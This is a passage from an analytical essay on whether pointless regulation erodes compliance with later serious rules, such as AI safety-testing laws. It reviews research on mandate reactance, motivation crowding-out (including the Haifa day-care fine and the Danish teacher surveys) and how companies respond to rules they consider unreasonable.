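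But Albarracin and colleagues asked about the required vaccine, whereas the German researchers asked about a different one. Both sets of results may be right, since a mandate can raise uptake of the required vaccine and lower uptake of others. The American study hints at how this could happen. Among people prone to reactance, those whose employer required the vaccine felt less moral obligation to get it than those with a free choice (2.98 against 3.29), although they were more likely to intend to get it. This hardly matters for a vaccine, which works just as well on people who take it reluctantly, but a safety test may work less well when the people running it are reluctant.

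### Real mandates

Outside experiments, the evidence is correlational. Nadler discusses a 1988 telephone survey in which some Americans said the tax authority had made a friend, neighbor or coworker pay more than they owed. These people thought tax law less fair and were more inclined to cheat than other respondents. But people who already plan to cheat may be more willing to believe such stories, and the survey covered only tax law.

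*How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities* reports a preregistered survey of German parents that studied reactance to an actual mandate, the country's compulsory measles vaccination. The more the mandate angered parents, the less likely their children were to have had two other recommended vaccines. The link weakened but remained when the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, such as confidence in vaccines. The survey measured vaccinations children had received, not just parents' intentions, but reluctance to vaccinate may have caused the anger rather than the other way around.

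The sharpest dispute is over vaccine mandates in US states. In 2024, Rains and Richards compared states that required COVID-19 vaccination with states that banned such requirements. They reported that mandates had reduced uptake of COVID-19 boosters, adult flu vaccines and child flu vaccines, which would be spillover across whole populations. But Fitzgerald, in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, reran their analysis without controlling for the share of people in each state who had had a COVID-19 vaccination. All three results changed sign, so that mandates were associated with higher uptake.

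| Estimated difference, mandate states against ban states | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Flu vaccine, adults | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Flu vaccine, children | −0.179 | +0.079 |

Controlling for states' COVID-19 vaccination rates can make different states look alike, because a mandate may itself change that rate. Suppose that mandates have no effect on flu shots, and that half the people who willingly get a COVID-19 vaccine also get a flu shot, while nobody else does. In one state, 60% of people are willing, and a mandate pushes another 10% into getting the COVID-19 vaccine. In a second state, 70% are willing and there is no mandate. Both states have a COVID-19 vaccination rate of 70%, so an analyst who controls for that rate will treat them as alike. But flu uptake is 30% in the first state and 35% in the second. The mandate will seem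 to have lowered flu uptake by five percentage points, when the difference is actually due to the first state having fewer willing people.

Statisticians call a variable like this a bad control. Fitzgerald's other example is a well-known mistake about smoking in pregnancy. Smoking lowers birth weight, and when researchers control for birth weight, smoking can appear to protect babies. This is because the underweight babies of nonsmokers often have some other problem, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

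Rains and Richards could reply that mandates had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination in their data, in which case the control would not cause this bias. But they noted that they had too little data to detect a small effect, and Fitzgerald cites studies in several countries, including the United States, that found large effects.

His own figures don't show that mandates increase the uptake of other vaccines, and he doesn't claim that they do. Without the control, the analysis only compares two kinds of state. A state whose voters like vaccines is probably more likely to impose a mandate, and would have had more flu shots even without one. A better test would track flu vaccine uptake in each state from before the mandates and check whether it changed more in the states that imposed them. The dispute offers no good evidence for or against spillover.

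### Unjust, compulsory or pointless

None of these researchers tested a rule whose only fault was that it achieved nothing. Nadler, Mullen and Robinson varied injustice, and the vaccination researchers varied whether vaccination was compulsory. Nadler suggests that "downright foolish" laws would also reduce respect for law, but she chose the laws in her experiment because readers found them unjust.

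The difference matters because contempt for an unjust rule may spread to other rules even if contempt for a silly one does not. Mullen and Nadler's students without a strong moral view of abortion still thought the conviction less fair than the acquittal, but they didn't take more pens after it. If anything, they took fewer. Only students whose moral convictions were at stake seemed to react, and few people have moral convictions about paperwork. Some AI engineers might, if they believe that advanced AI could kill people. They may see a sham safety rule as a moral wrong and respond more as the pro-choice students did, though they are also the people least likely to neglect a serious safety rule.

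Theater and serious regulation are both compulsory, so if compulsion alone caused the harm, a useful early rule would weaken later compliance as much as a useless one. But people's opinion of the rule seems to matter, because in the German experiment the vaccine mandate annoyed its opponents and pleased its supporters. Thinking a rule is pointless is one reason to oppose it, but people also opposed the mandate because they doubted the vaccine's safety or objected to government interference.

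That same experiment came closest to varying how pointless a rule seemed, because some participants were told what high vaccination rates achieve. This explanation reduced reactance to the mandate. Among opponents, the estimated loss of flu-shot intention shrank from 0.85 to 0.70 points, a little under a fifth. An earlier experiment, *Herd immunity communication counters detrimental effects of selective vaccination mandates* (Sprengholz and Betsch, 2020), also supports explaining a mandate's purpose. But most of the opponents' resentment in the first experiment remained after the explanation. The participants who read no explanation weren't really facing a useless rule either, since anyone living through a pandemic could guess what a vaccine was for.

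Pointless rules could also affect later behavior without causing contempt, as when people stop noticing warnings that are usually false. A test of contempt would have to rule that out. The traffic-light game from Gächter and colleagues could serve as an inexpensive version of the ideal test described earlier. Half the participants would start with a rule that protects a donation to charity and half with a rule they knew did nothing. Everyone would then face the same clearly important rule.

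Without such a test, we can only guess at *s*, the share of lost willingness that spreads to a later rule. We can't estimate it from the experiments described here because they didn't measure how much less willing people became to obey the first rule. The evidence from the pens is very thin, but it suggests that for a rule people merely find silly, *s* is closer to zero than to the one half used earlier for illustration. If *s* were one tenth and the other shares stayed at one half, a 7-point loss of willingness to obey the early rule would lower a company's compliance with the later one by less than a fifth of a percentage point. If a whole team of engineers came to see the early rule as a moral fraud, both the original loss and the share that spreads could be several times larger.

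## Do rules drive out the wish to act well?

An early rule could weaken later compliance even without causing contempt. An engineer may think a rule sensible and still care less about the work once a law requires it. Motivation crowding happens when an outside rule, payment or penalty changes people's intrinsic motivation. Researchers call it crowding out when that motivation weakens and crowding in when it grows stronger.

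The idea began in psychology, where intrinsic motivation meant interest in a task. Feldman (2011) points out in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* that lawyers and economists have since stretched the term to cover morality, duty, fairness and legitimacy. Many of the experiments still involve tasks people enjoy, so their results may not apply to duties people take seriously.

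### Why a rule might change motivation

Suppose an engineer tests every new model for dangerous abilities because she worries about what it might do, and then a law requires those tests. Researchers have proposed three reasons why she might come to care less.

A law that requires safety tests may weaken an engineer's own wish to run them by reducing her sense of autonomy. According to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, people stay interested in an activity partly because they feel they chose it. If the engineer comes to feel that she is testing because an official told her to, her own interest may fade. The law may also shift her attention from what is right to what is required. Once ten tests are required, she may stop at ten, although she used to go on until she was satisfied. She may also take the law as a sign that officials don't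 trust her to do the work unasked, and people who feel distrusted tend to put in less effort. In all these ways, she may stop thinking of the tests as her own concern without feeling reactance, the anger at a lost freedom that appeared in the vaccine experiments.

The same law could also crowd motivation in. It might persuade her managers that the tests matter, so they finally give her time to do them properly, or assure her that competitors can't gain by skipping them. Parents buckle their children into car seats even where no police officer could see them, and laws probably helped start that habit. Feldman notes that even Deci, whose experiments started the research on crowding out, accepts that outside rewards can increase intrinsic motivation.

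Theory predicts that a rule will strengthen people's own motivation ("crowding in") when they see it as supporting their work and weaken it ("crowding out") when they see it as controlling them. *Temporal Dynamics in Public Employee Regulation, Perceptions, and Motivation* (Lundberg Hansen and Bøgh Andersen, 2025) lists conditions for this from the economist Bruno Frey. Crowding out is more likely when the work is interesting, so that people have some motivation to lose, when they had little say in the rule, and when the rule treats everyone alike and compels rather than persuades. Frey also expected rules to reduce motivation more than rewards do. A detailed statute on safety testing, written without the engineers who do the testing, would meet most of these conditions.

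### When crowding out matters

Even if a rule crowds out motivation, it may still improve behavior:

total effect = direct effect of the rule + (change in intrinsic motivation × effect of motivation on behavior)

Suppose a hypothetical company runs 100 safety tests a year, 60 of them carefully. A new law lowers its engineers' motivation by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each lost point means half a careful test fewer, so the company loses 5 careful tests. If the law also brings inspectors who can spot careless work, and their presence adds 20 careful tests, the net gain is 15 and the company ends up with 75. If the law only requires a signed form that hardly anyone checks, it might add 2 careful tests, for a net loss of 3 and a total of 57.

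The engineers lose the same amount of motivation in both cases, but only the law with inspectors has a direct effect that makes up for the loss. That effect disappears when a legislature repeals the rule, and it doesn't extend to work outside the rule's scope. In those cases, only the change in motivation remains.

### Puzzles and minimum payments

In 1971 Deci had 24 students work on puzzles in three sessions. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Each session included eight minutes of free time, and Deci timed how long the students kept working on the puzzles. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less of this time on puzzles in the third session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. With only twelve students in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

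Later experiments give better evidence. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, pooled 142 randomized laboratory experiments. After the rewards stopped, people who had received them did 0.28 standard deviations less of the activity in their free time. The drop was 0.39 for money and other tangible rewards, about the same as in Nadler's first experiment. Unexpected rewards had no detectable effect, which is consistent with the harm coming from working for the reward. Praise raised free-time activity by 0.33, a clear case of crowding in.

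The effect is weaker on other measures. Rewards made little difference overall to how interesting people said they had found the task. In workplaces, Lehtivuori found no significant correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation (.05), and only a weak negative one (−.10) where employees saw the pay more as control than as feedback.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested a requirement, which is closer to a rule than a reward is. In its game, one player, the agent, chose how many of 120 points to give up for another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 under it and 23 when the principal left them free, although purely selfish agents would have given more with a minimum than without one. Most of the agents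 who reacted badly to the minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

A minimum of 20 points did much less harm, because it forced the least generous agents to give more. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a demanding rule can make up for lost motivation. The result may not be robust, since Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner later repeated the game with other groups of students and mostly found smaller losses. If the original finding holds outside the laboratory, the riskiest safety law would set a standard well below what careful companies already do.

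### The day-care fine

The most famous evidence comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents often came late and a teacher had to stay with the children. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups at ten centers for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week five, six of the centers, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were more than ten minutes late. At the start of week 17, they dropped the fine without explanation.

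| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centers removed it. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and that the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The 10-shekel fine was also cheap, since a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

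Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't involve crowding out. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no penalty for coming late, so parents might have feared that the center would eventually expel their child if they were always late. When the center announced a fine of 10 shekels, they could then have concluded that nothing worse would happen. The researchers also suggest that some parents' lateness may encourage others to be late, because a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two. They can't tell from their data whether the fine changed what parents knew or what they thought acceptable.

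Late pick-ups at the six centers fell to an average of 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. This gradual rise fits the idea that parents were learning what they could get away with. If the fine had immediately replaced their sense of duty with a price for being late, lateness should have jumped in the first week. But the fine may still have crowded out that sense of duty, because a social norm can also erode gradually as parents see others arriving late.

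The two explanations have different implications for a regulator. If parents learned that the center was lenient, the problem is weak penalties. A company that receives a trivial fine for breaking a rule may conclude that the agency will never do anything serious, and it could then comply less with the agency's next rule even if its motives haven't changed. The agency could correct that belief by punishing the next offense severely, but lost motivation would be harder to restore.

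Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly found the opposite. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the day-care situation to people online and asked how late they expected to be. A fine made them expect to be late less often and didn't change their moral concern about lateness in the way the original explanation requires. But people reading a story can't learn over several weeks how much lateness a center will tolerate. Their answers resemble the first week in Haifa, when lateness also fell.

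Real parents in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, also came late less often after the town introduced a fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups across the town's 32 after-school centers fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had consulted parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

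Deschamps and Pénin think this design avoided crowding out and may even have strengthened parents' own motivation. However, they compared only the year before with the year after, and had no other town to show what would have happened anyway. The fine also differed from the one in Haifa in several ways. Consultation may have preserved parents' sense of duty, or the threat of exclusion may have stopped them from concluding that a small payment was the worst that could happen.

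### Pooled results on performance

For a law, the total effect on behavior matters more than how people feel about a task. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, is the largest pooled analysis in economics of how financial incentives affect performance. It combines 1,568 estimates from 44 studies of tasks that range from schoolwork to giving blood. Journals and researchers tend to favor striking results, and after Cala and colleagues corrected for this publication bias, the effect was about zero in field experiments and a correlation of 0.07 in laboratory experiments (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14).

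The analysis measured the total effect of incentives, so it doesn't show whether crowding out is weak. A total near zero could mean that money neither motivates people much nor crowds out much of their other motivation, or that money has a real direct effect, which crowding out cancels. Cala and colleagues suggest other possibilities, such as rewards distracting people from the task. The result does count against the strong claim that incentives usually backfire, since the average would then be clearly negative.

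Their criticism of the psychological research is more directly relevant to crowding out. They discuss earlier pooled analyses in psychology, none of which corrected for publication bias. They also cite a review of 82 papers in which the typical experiment had only 15 people in each group. Small studies produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish large effects. Lehtivuori drew only on published articles, so the 0.28 may be too high as well.

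The last term in the arithmetic, the effect of motivation on behavior, has stronger support. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 40 years of research covering 212,468 people at school, at work and in physical activities. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance whether or not people also had incentives, with correlations from .21 to .45. The correlation was weaker where incentives depended directly on performance, as one would expect if the incentives were partly driving performance instead. Some of the correlation may also arise because people enjoy what they are good at.

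Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, and incentives its quantity. If the same is true of safety testing, a law that measures compliance by the number of tests could lead a company to run more tests while its engineers gave each one less attention. The company's formal compliance would look better, and an agency that read only its reports might not notice the loss of substantive compliance.

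### Whether the damage lasts

The third premise is that the harm lasts until the serious rule takes effect. Self-determination theory gives some reason to expect this. People who act only to get a reward or avoid a penalty tend to stop when it ends, and they may have lost their earlier interest by then. But most laboratory experiments measure what people choose to do in their free time within minutes of the reward, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

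The Haifa study followed parents for longer. Late pick-ups at the six centers averaged 18.5 a week from the fifth week of the fine until its end, and 18.7 in the four weeks after the centers removed it. So the fine seems to have deterred almost nobody by then, and its effect on parents showed no sign of fading. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that four weeks should have been enough for some recovery, because parents had taken only two or three weeks to adjust to the fine. They had to add another social norm to explain why there was none, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." The other explanation is that parents had learned that the center was lenient, and removing the fine gave them no reason to change their minds. Neither explanation predicts what would have happened a year later.

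Evidence from Danish teachers covers thirteen years. Until 2013, their union and employers negotiated the rules on working hours, and teachers could decide much of their own schedule. Then negotiations failed, and the employers locked out about 67,000 teachers for 25 days. Parliament imposed new rules, effective August 2014, that gave principals control of teachers' hours. A new agreement loosened the rules in August 2021, but they remained stricter than in 2010.

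Lundberg Hansen and Bøgh Andersen compared surveys of teachers from 2010, 2014 and 2023. They measured intrinsic motivation by asking teachers how far they agreed with statements such as "My work is very exciting", and also asked what teachers thought of the rules. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and a higher score for the rules means teachers saw them as more supportive.

| | 2010 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
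| Intrinsic motivation | 0.844 | 0.782 | 0.719 |
| Opinion of the rules | 0.526 | 0.349 | 0.503 |
| Share of invited teachers who responded | 99.9% | 39.2% | 32.1% |

Motivation fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation over the whole period. It was lower in 2023 than in 2014, even though the rules had become looser and teachers liked them better. Lundberg Hansen and Bøgh Andersen suggest that motivation may recover slowly after restrictive rules have crowded it out.

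A school reform also arrived with the 2014 rules. It lengthened the school day and was still in force in 2023. Schools also placed more children with mental and physical difficulties in ordinary classes, and many teachers complained that they lacked the time and resources to help them. All Danish public schools went through these changes together, so the researchers had no control group of similar teachers whose working-hours rules had stayed the same. Without one, they couldn't tell how far motivation would have fallen anyway, and the rules might account for nearly all of the fall or almost none of it.

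A change in survey method also makes the drop between 2010 and 2014 hard to interpret. In 2010 the researchers handed out paper questionnaires at staff meetings, and almost everyone filled one in. They emailed the later surveys, and most teachers didn't respond. There is stronger evidence for the later drop, because motivation also fell by 0.044, about a quarter of a standard deviation, among the 257 teachers who answered in both 2014 and 2023. But these teachers were nine years older by then, and enthusiasm may fade over a career under any rules.

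The timing of the surveys also weakens them as evidence of lasting damage. The 2014 questions asked what the new rules "will" do, which suggests that many teachers answered before they had worked under them for long, if at all. Nobody surveyed them again until 2023. Their motivation could have dropped to, say, 0.65 by 2021 and then recovered to 0.719 once the rules loosened, which would mean the loosening worked. A survey in early 2021 would have distinguished this from a continuous decline.

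So the evidence doesn't give a figure for *t*, the share of the loss in willingness that remains after the wait. In Haifa it was close to 1 after four weeks, and the Danish results are compatible with anything from no recovery to almost complete recovery. Staff turnover limits *t* in companies. If a fifth of the engineers leave each year, only about half of the original staff remain after three years, so *t* would be at most about one half unless newcomers pick up the attitude from their colleagues, as they well might.

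### Crowding out without contempt

A rule can crowd out motivation without seeming pointless, so crowding out is not further evidence that pointless rules do harm. The day-care fine addressed a real problem, and parents could easily see why teachers wanted to go home. If the fine weakened their sense of duty, the problem was a badly chosen penalty for a sensible rule. A useful law on safety testing could likewise weaken the motivation of an engineer who had been doing the tests out of conscience.

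A pointless rule, on the other hand, may leave motivation unchanged. If a law makes the engineer file the same form with three agencies, she may despise the form and still care about dangerous models as much as she did before. She tests models because she believes one could help someone build a weapon, and the form gives her no reason to doubt that.

The Danish surveys suggest that teachers' respect for the rules and their motivation can change independently. Between 2014 and 2023, teachers' opinion of the rules improved by 0.15 while their motivation fell by 0.06. In any one year, teachers who thought better of the rules were also more motivated, with correlations between .20 and .31, but this may be because cheerful teachers judge both their jobs and the rules more kindly. Among teachers surveyed twice, those whose opinion of the rules had improved showed no detectable gain in motivation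 compared with the others. Only 211 of the teachers surveyed twice gave complete answers, so this comparison could have missed a small effect.

Rules that seem pointless might still indirectly crowd out the wish to act well. In 2010 the rules required teachers to write a plan for every student. In the survey, the researchers asked some questions about whether the plans were a waste of time and another about whether they made teachers feel that nobody trusted them to do their work. The answers correlated strongly enough for the researchers to combine them into a single score. Disgruntled teachers may simply have agreed with every complaint, or teachers who saw no other use for a plan may have decided that its real purpose was to check up on them. If engineers draw the same conclusion about a pointless safety report, it could weaken their motivation by making them feel distrusted, with no direct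 reduction in risk to offset the loss.

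## How companies respond to rules they think unreasonable

The fourth premise is that when people become less willing to comply, it affects what their company does. This depends on who in the company resents the rule and what that person controls.

### Who holds the attitude

Susan Silbey, a professor at MIT, and Garry Gray studied university laboratories, trucking operations and a Canadian factory that made steel and car parts. The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012) reports Silbey's conclusion that people in the same organization respond to regulation very differently, depending on how much contact they have with the officials who enforce it.

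In a small firm, the owner usually deals with the inspector and decides what to spend. *Government regulation, business leaders' motivations and environmental performance of SMEs* (Graafland and Bovenberg, 2019) cites research showing that owners or directors of smaller firms tend to handle environmental matters themselves, while larger firms often delegate them. If an owner stops taking regulation seriously, *c*, the share of lost willingness that shows up in the company's behavior, could be close to 1.

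Large firms have routines, such as calendar deadlines and legal review, that work whatever employees think of a rule. A lawyer will advise obeying a serious rule with heavy penalties even if she thought the previous rule was silly. For formal compliance, *c* may therefore be near zero. But a lawyer can't tell how hard an engineer looked for a fault, so the quality of that work still depends on the engineer and on the managers who give her time for it. A contemptuous executive could also do more damage than many contemptuous engineers, because he can cut the testing budget.

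Studies of company size have had mixed results. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, by Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, reviews 35 studies of how organizations respond to regulators. Of the eight that looked at size, five found that larger organizations were less likely to comply, two found better conduct in larger ones, and one found no difference. Larger firms may have more equipment that can break a rule, whatever their managers think of the rule.

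### Unreasonable rules and legalistic inspectors

The best-known account of business resentment of regulation is *Going by the Book*, by Bardach and Kagan (1982). They call a requirement unreasonable if obeying it wouldn't bring the intended benefit, if it costs clearly more than it is worth, or if something much cheaper would do the same job. Only the first kind resembles regulatory theater.

They also distinguish rules that are unreasonable overall from rules that are unreasonable at a particular site. A rule can do a lot of good across a country and still be absurd in one factory. So a legislature could repeal all regulatory theater and still leave many managers with a rule that is pointless where they work.

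Their opening example is a safety director at an aluminum company, whom they call Al Schaefer. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required a second exit in public gathering places such as restaurants. An inspector applied the rule to ten lunchrooms in a smelting plant, in case molten metal spilled into the corridor outside and started a fire. The lunchrooms had cinder-block walls, and Schaefer said the only thing in them that could burn was the wooden door. No similar accident had happened in 15 years. The new doors would cost $60,000 in all, which he wanted to spend on more serious dangers.

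OSHA's inspectors had little freedom to overlook such violations. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, define legalistic enforcement as the strict application of rules, with notices and fines for each violation. Bardach and Kagan argue that this style does harm when inspectors use it on companies that already take safety seriously. Managers who feel treated as offenders become resentful and do only what the citation demands. They also stop telling inspectors about hazards, since anything they admit could bring another citation. The agency then knows less about the real dangers, including those its important rules address.

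Pointless rules could weaken serious ones this way, but the evidence is mainly interviews with officials and regulated businesses. Bardach and Kagan did not check the details of Schaefer's story, and they concede that such horror stories may not be typical. The story doesn't show much spillover either. Schaefer's company received about 225 citations a year, yet a union safety officer and a regional OSHA official agreed that it had a positive attitude to safety. Schaefer complained that a bad rule took money from better uses.

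Bardach and Kagan imagined how an OSHA official would reply. The official would say that the agency covered almost five million workplaces and couldn't write a rule for each, that companies could apply for a waiver, and that inspectors with the power to ignore rules would be open to bribery and intimidation. In *Promoting Pragmatic Risk Regulation*, Rechtschaffen later considered whether discretion in enforcement is the right answer to complaints about rigid regulation.

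Studies that measure compliance also pose a problem for their account. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), a study of Danish farmers, found that formal inspections could improve compliance up to a point, though coercion by inspectors could backfire. Winter and May concluded that this counted against claims that legalism is harmful. Their earlier work on the same regulations, *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering* (May and Winter, 1999), found that agencies' enforcement decisions mattered more than the style of individual inspectors. Of the eight studies in Ishwardat and colleagues' review that compared deterrence with cooperation, four found similar effects, three favored deterrence and one favored cooperation.

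However, these studies compared ways of enforcing rules, and a strict inspector may be enforcing a sensible rule. The studies give good reason to doubt that strictness alone ruins compliance, but they don't show how a company behaves after a strict inspector has made it do something useless.

### Duty, penalties and knowing the rules

A pointless rule can make companies less willing to comply only if they were willing to begin with. Regulators often assume that there is a lot of this willingness. According to a popular saying, 20% of those subject to a rule will obey it automatically, 5% will try to evade it, and 75% will obey as long as they think the evaders will be caught.

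In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese traced this saying to the memoirs of Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles had no research behind his numbers and put the dishonest share at 2% or 3%. He was also writing about drivers who faced a ban on driving for pleasure, not companies. Coglianese thinks noncompliance may be normal among businesses, and cites an official estimate that perhaps 75% of major American polluters break an environmental requirement every year. If so, many companies may have less goodwill to lose than the saying suggests.

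Still, people who run businesses often say that duty matters to them. In research by Peter May, which Ishwardat and colleagues summarize, they named these reasons for complying:

| Reason for complying | Danish farmers | US homebuilders | US boatyard operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspection in the past five years | 71% | 100% | 91% |
| A civic duty to comply | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Reputation | 35% | 78% | 87% |
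| Fear of penalties | 40% | 29% | 65% |

Winter and May also found that Danish farmers' sense of duty and their wish for other people's approval were as influential as their calculations of cost and penalty, although people may claim a sense of duty because it sounds better than fear. All eight studies in the review that measured motives such as duty and personal norms linked them to better conduct. So if a pointless rule weakened a business owner's sense of duty, the owner's conduct could worsen even if the penalties stayed the same.

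Winter and May found that farmers' awareness of the rules also played a critical role in compliance. Even a useless early rule could raise awareness if the adviser a farmer hires to deal with it later tells him about an important one. But Coglianese suggests, as a question for future research, that an accumulation of rules might make it harder for managers to know them all. It might also make regulation seem less reasonable and so less legitimate.

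Enforcement can offset a good deal of lost willingness to comply. Carrigan and Harrington describe a study of American pulp and paper mills in which each inspection cut average water pollution by 20%. In another study of the industry, one additional fine reduced the probability of violations across a state by 64% the next year. These effects belong to *G* in the formula. Proper inspection of the important rule could outweigh quite a lot of resentment, at least where inspectors can measure the result as easily as they can measure water pollution.

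### Directors' motives in small firms

Graafland and Bovenberg tried to measure how regulation affects the motives of people who run companies. In 2011, a survey organization invited 365,002 companies in 12 European countries to take part, and 13,637 responded. The analysis covers the 2,373 firms whose director answered and supplied all the necessary data. These firms had 22 employees on average.

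Directors named the main contributor to any reduction in their firm's energy use, waste and water use between 2007 and 2010. Legal requirements were credited by 6% to 8%, and their own initiatives by 40% to 50%. Most of the others answered "not applicable", probably because they hadn't reduced anything. The directors also rated how far they took voluntary social and environmental measures out of a feeling of responsibility or for personal satisfaction. These ratings served as the measure of intrinsic motivation.

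Graafland and Bovenberg then compared firms that credited the law with each of the other groups. The results are in standard deviations:

| Link with regulation | Compared with firms that credited themselves | Compared with firms that answered "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Environmental performance, directly | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Environmental performance, through motives | −0.12 | −0.01 |
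| Environmental performance, in total | −0.02 | +0.09 |

The −0.12 combines intrinsic motivation with motives such as profit and reputation. Intrinsic motivation accounts for most of it:

−0.28 × 0.75 × 0.43 ≈ −0.09.

Graafland and Bovenberg conclude that regulation helps where directors care little about the environment, but crowds out the motivation of those who care, which cancels the benefit. They estimate that a director's motivation has an effect of 0.75 on the firm's voluntary initiatives, which in turn have an effect of 0.43 on its performance.

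The comparison may have produced this pattern by itself, even if environmental law has no effect on anyone's motivation. Directors who care about waste would have cut it before any law made them, so they would credit themselves. Directors who don't care would cut it only because the law forced them to, or not at all. The directors of firms that credit the law would then be much less motivated than those of firms that credit themselves, and about as motivated as those of firms that did nothing. Graafland and Bovenberg found roughly this pattern. Across all 2,373 firms, the correlation between regulation and intrinsic motivation was only −.03 and not statistically significant.

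The researchers recognized this danger and tested for it. They used the share of women managers to check whether motivation affected how much credit directors gave the law, because firms with more women managers reported higher intrinsic motivation. They found no sign of an effect. But this check works only if the share of women managers affects directors' answers through motivation alone, and the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

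The response rate was 3.7%, and directors who cared about the subject may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Graafland and Bovenberg found signs of this in the answers on intrinsic motivation and adjusted for it statistically. At each firm, the same director reported the motives, the firm's performance and the cause of any improvement. "Performance" meant setting environmental targets and reporting on them, which a firm could do without reducing its water use.

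The study's evidence on the fourth premise is the link between a director's motives and what the firm does. The 0.75 above makes this link look strong, but the simple correlations are much lower, at 0.15 between intrinsic motivation and voluntary initiatives and 0.19 between intrinsic motivation and performance. Even in firms small enough for one person to run, the director's attitude seems to explain only a little of the difference in conduct. Graafland and Bovenberg expect crowding out to be less likely in large companies, and they did not ask directors whether the laws seemed pointless.

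### Companies that fight the regulator

Companies, unlike most individuals, can respond to an unwelcome law by persuading the government to restrain the regulator. Christine Parker studied how this happened in Australia in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006), after the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission pursued companies that had secretly agreed on prices or divided up markets. She drew on 83 interviews with commission staff, business people and lawyers, and focused on four cases that staff considered especially successful.

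The penalties were too small to deter anyone who only weighed costs and benefits. In a case about fire protection equipment, the companies' illegal profits were more than 50 times the penalties. The commission therefore relied on long investigations and bad publicity, and it insisted that offenders admit what they had done. This partly worked, in that most cases ended in a settlement and lawyers reported more demand for training and internal checks.

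But many executives didn't think price-fixing was morally serious. It had been normal business in Australia before a 1974 law, and the penalties were civil rather than criminal. One managing director said he had knowingly broken the law to save manufacturing jobs, but the commission's public statements portrayed such conduct as profiteering. The transport company TNT settled for 6 million Australian dollars and then publicly denied any guilt. Executives complained that the commission was unfair and treated honest business people like criminals. Several lawyers said its methods had destroyed their clients' own motivation to comply.

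Big companies also complained to government ministers, including the prime minister. The government ordered a review of the law, which led to new procedures for the commission. Businesses disliked the deputy head's vigorous enforcement. The government didn't reappoint him, and it left his post empty for three years. The chairman, Allan Fels, got a final term of less than four years instead of the usual five, and his successor was more acceptable to business.

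Parker describes a "compliance trap" in which a regulator that goes easy on companies changes nothing, while one that condemns them without political support loses its legitimacy and then its power. She proposes political backing, including criminal penalties that show society takes the offense seriously. Australia later made cartels a crime, but Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?* describes research questioning whether criminal penalties would deter businesses or persuade them that cartels are wrong.

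Australian cartel law was not theater, since cartels overcharge their customers. The executives objected that the law lacked moral weight, not that obeying it achieved nothing. A company facing a truly pointless rule would have an even stronger complaint to take to a minister. If the minister then weakened the whole agency, enforcement of its important rules would suffer too, even if nobody in the company had become less willing to obey them. In the formula, this would lower *G*, because the agency could no longer credibly threaten penalties. Parker documents the pressure on the commission, but she doesn't show that its enforcement of other laws declined.

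Her evidence about motivation is weaker than her evidence about lobbying. The lawyers were describing their clients' state of mind, and executives who want a more lenient regulator have reason to sound aggrieved. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen recommend anonymous surveys to get beyond such political debate. According to Ishwardat and colleagues, a 2009 study by Parker and Nielsen found that companies that regulators treated informally and without coercion had a better opinion of the regulator but did not comply more. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, although contempt for a regulator might still reduce compliance more than goodwill increases it.

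### Complying in form only

A company may also neglect a serious rule out of habit, without resenting it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but contained little detail on how to comply. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. These measures showed good intentions but didn't necessarily change whom the company hired or promoted. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. She found that courts increasingly accepted such measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, which gave other employers a reason to adopt them.

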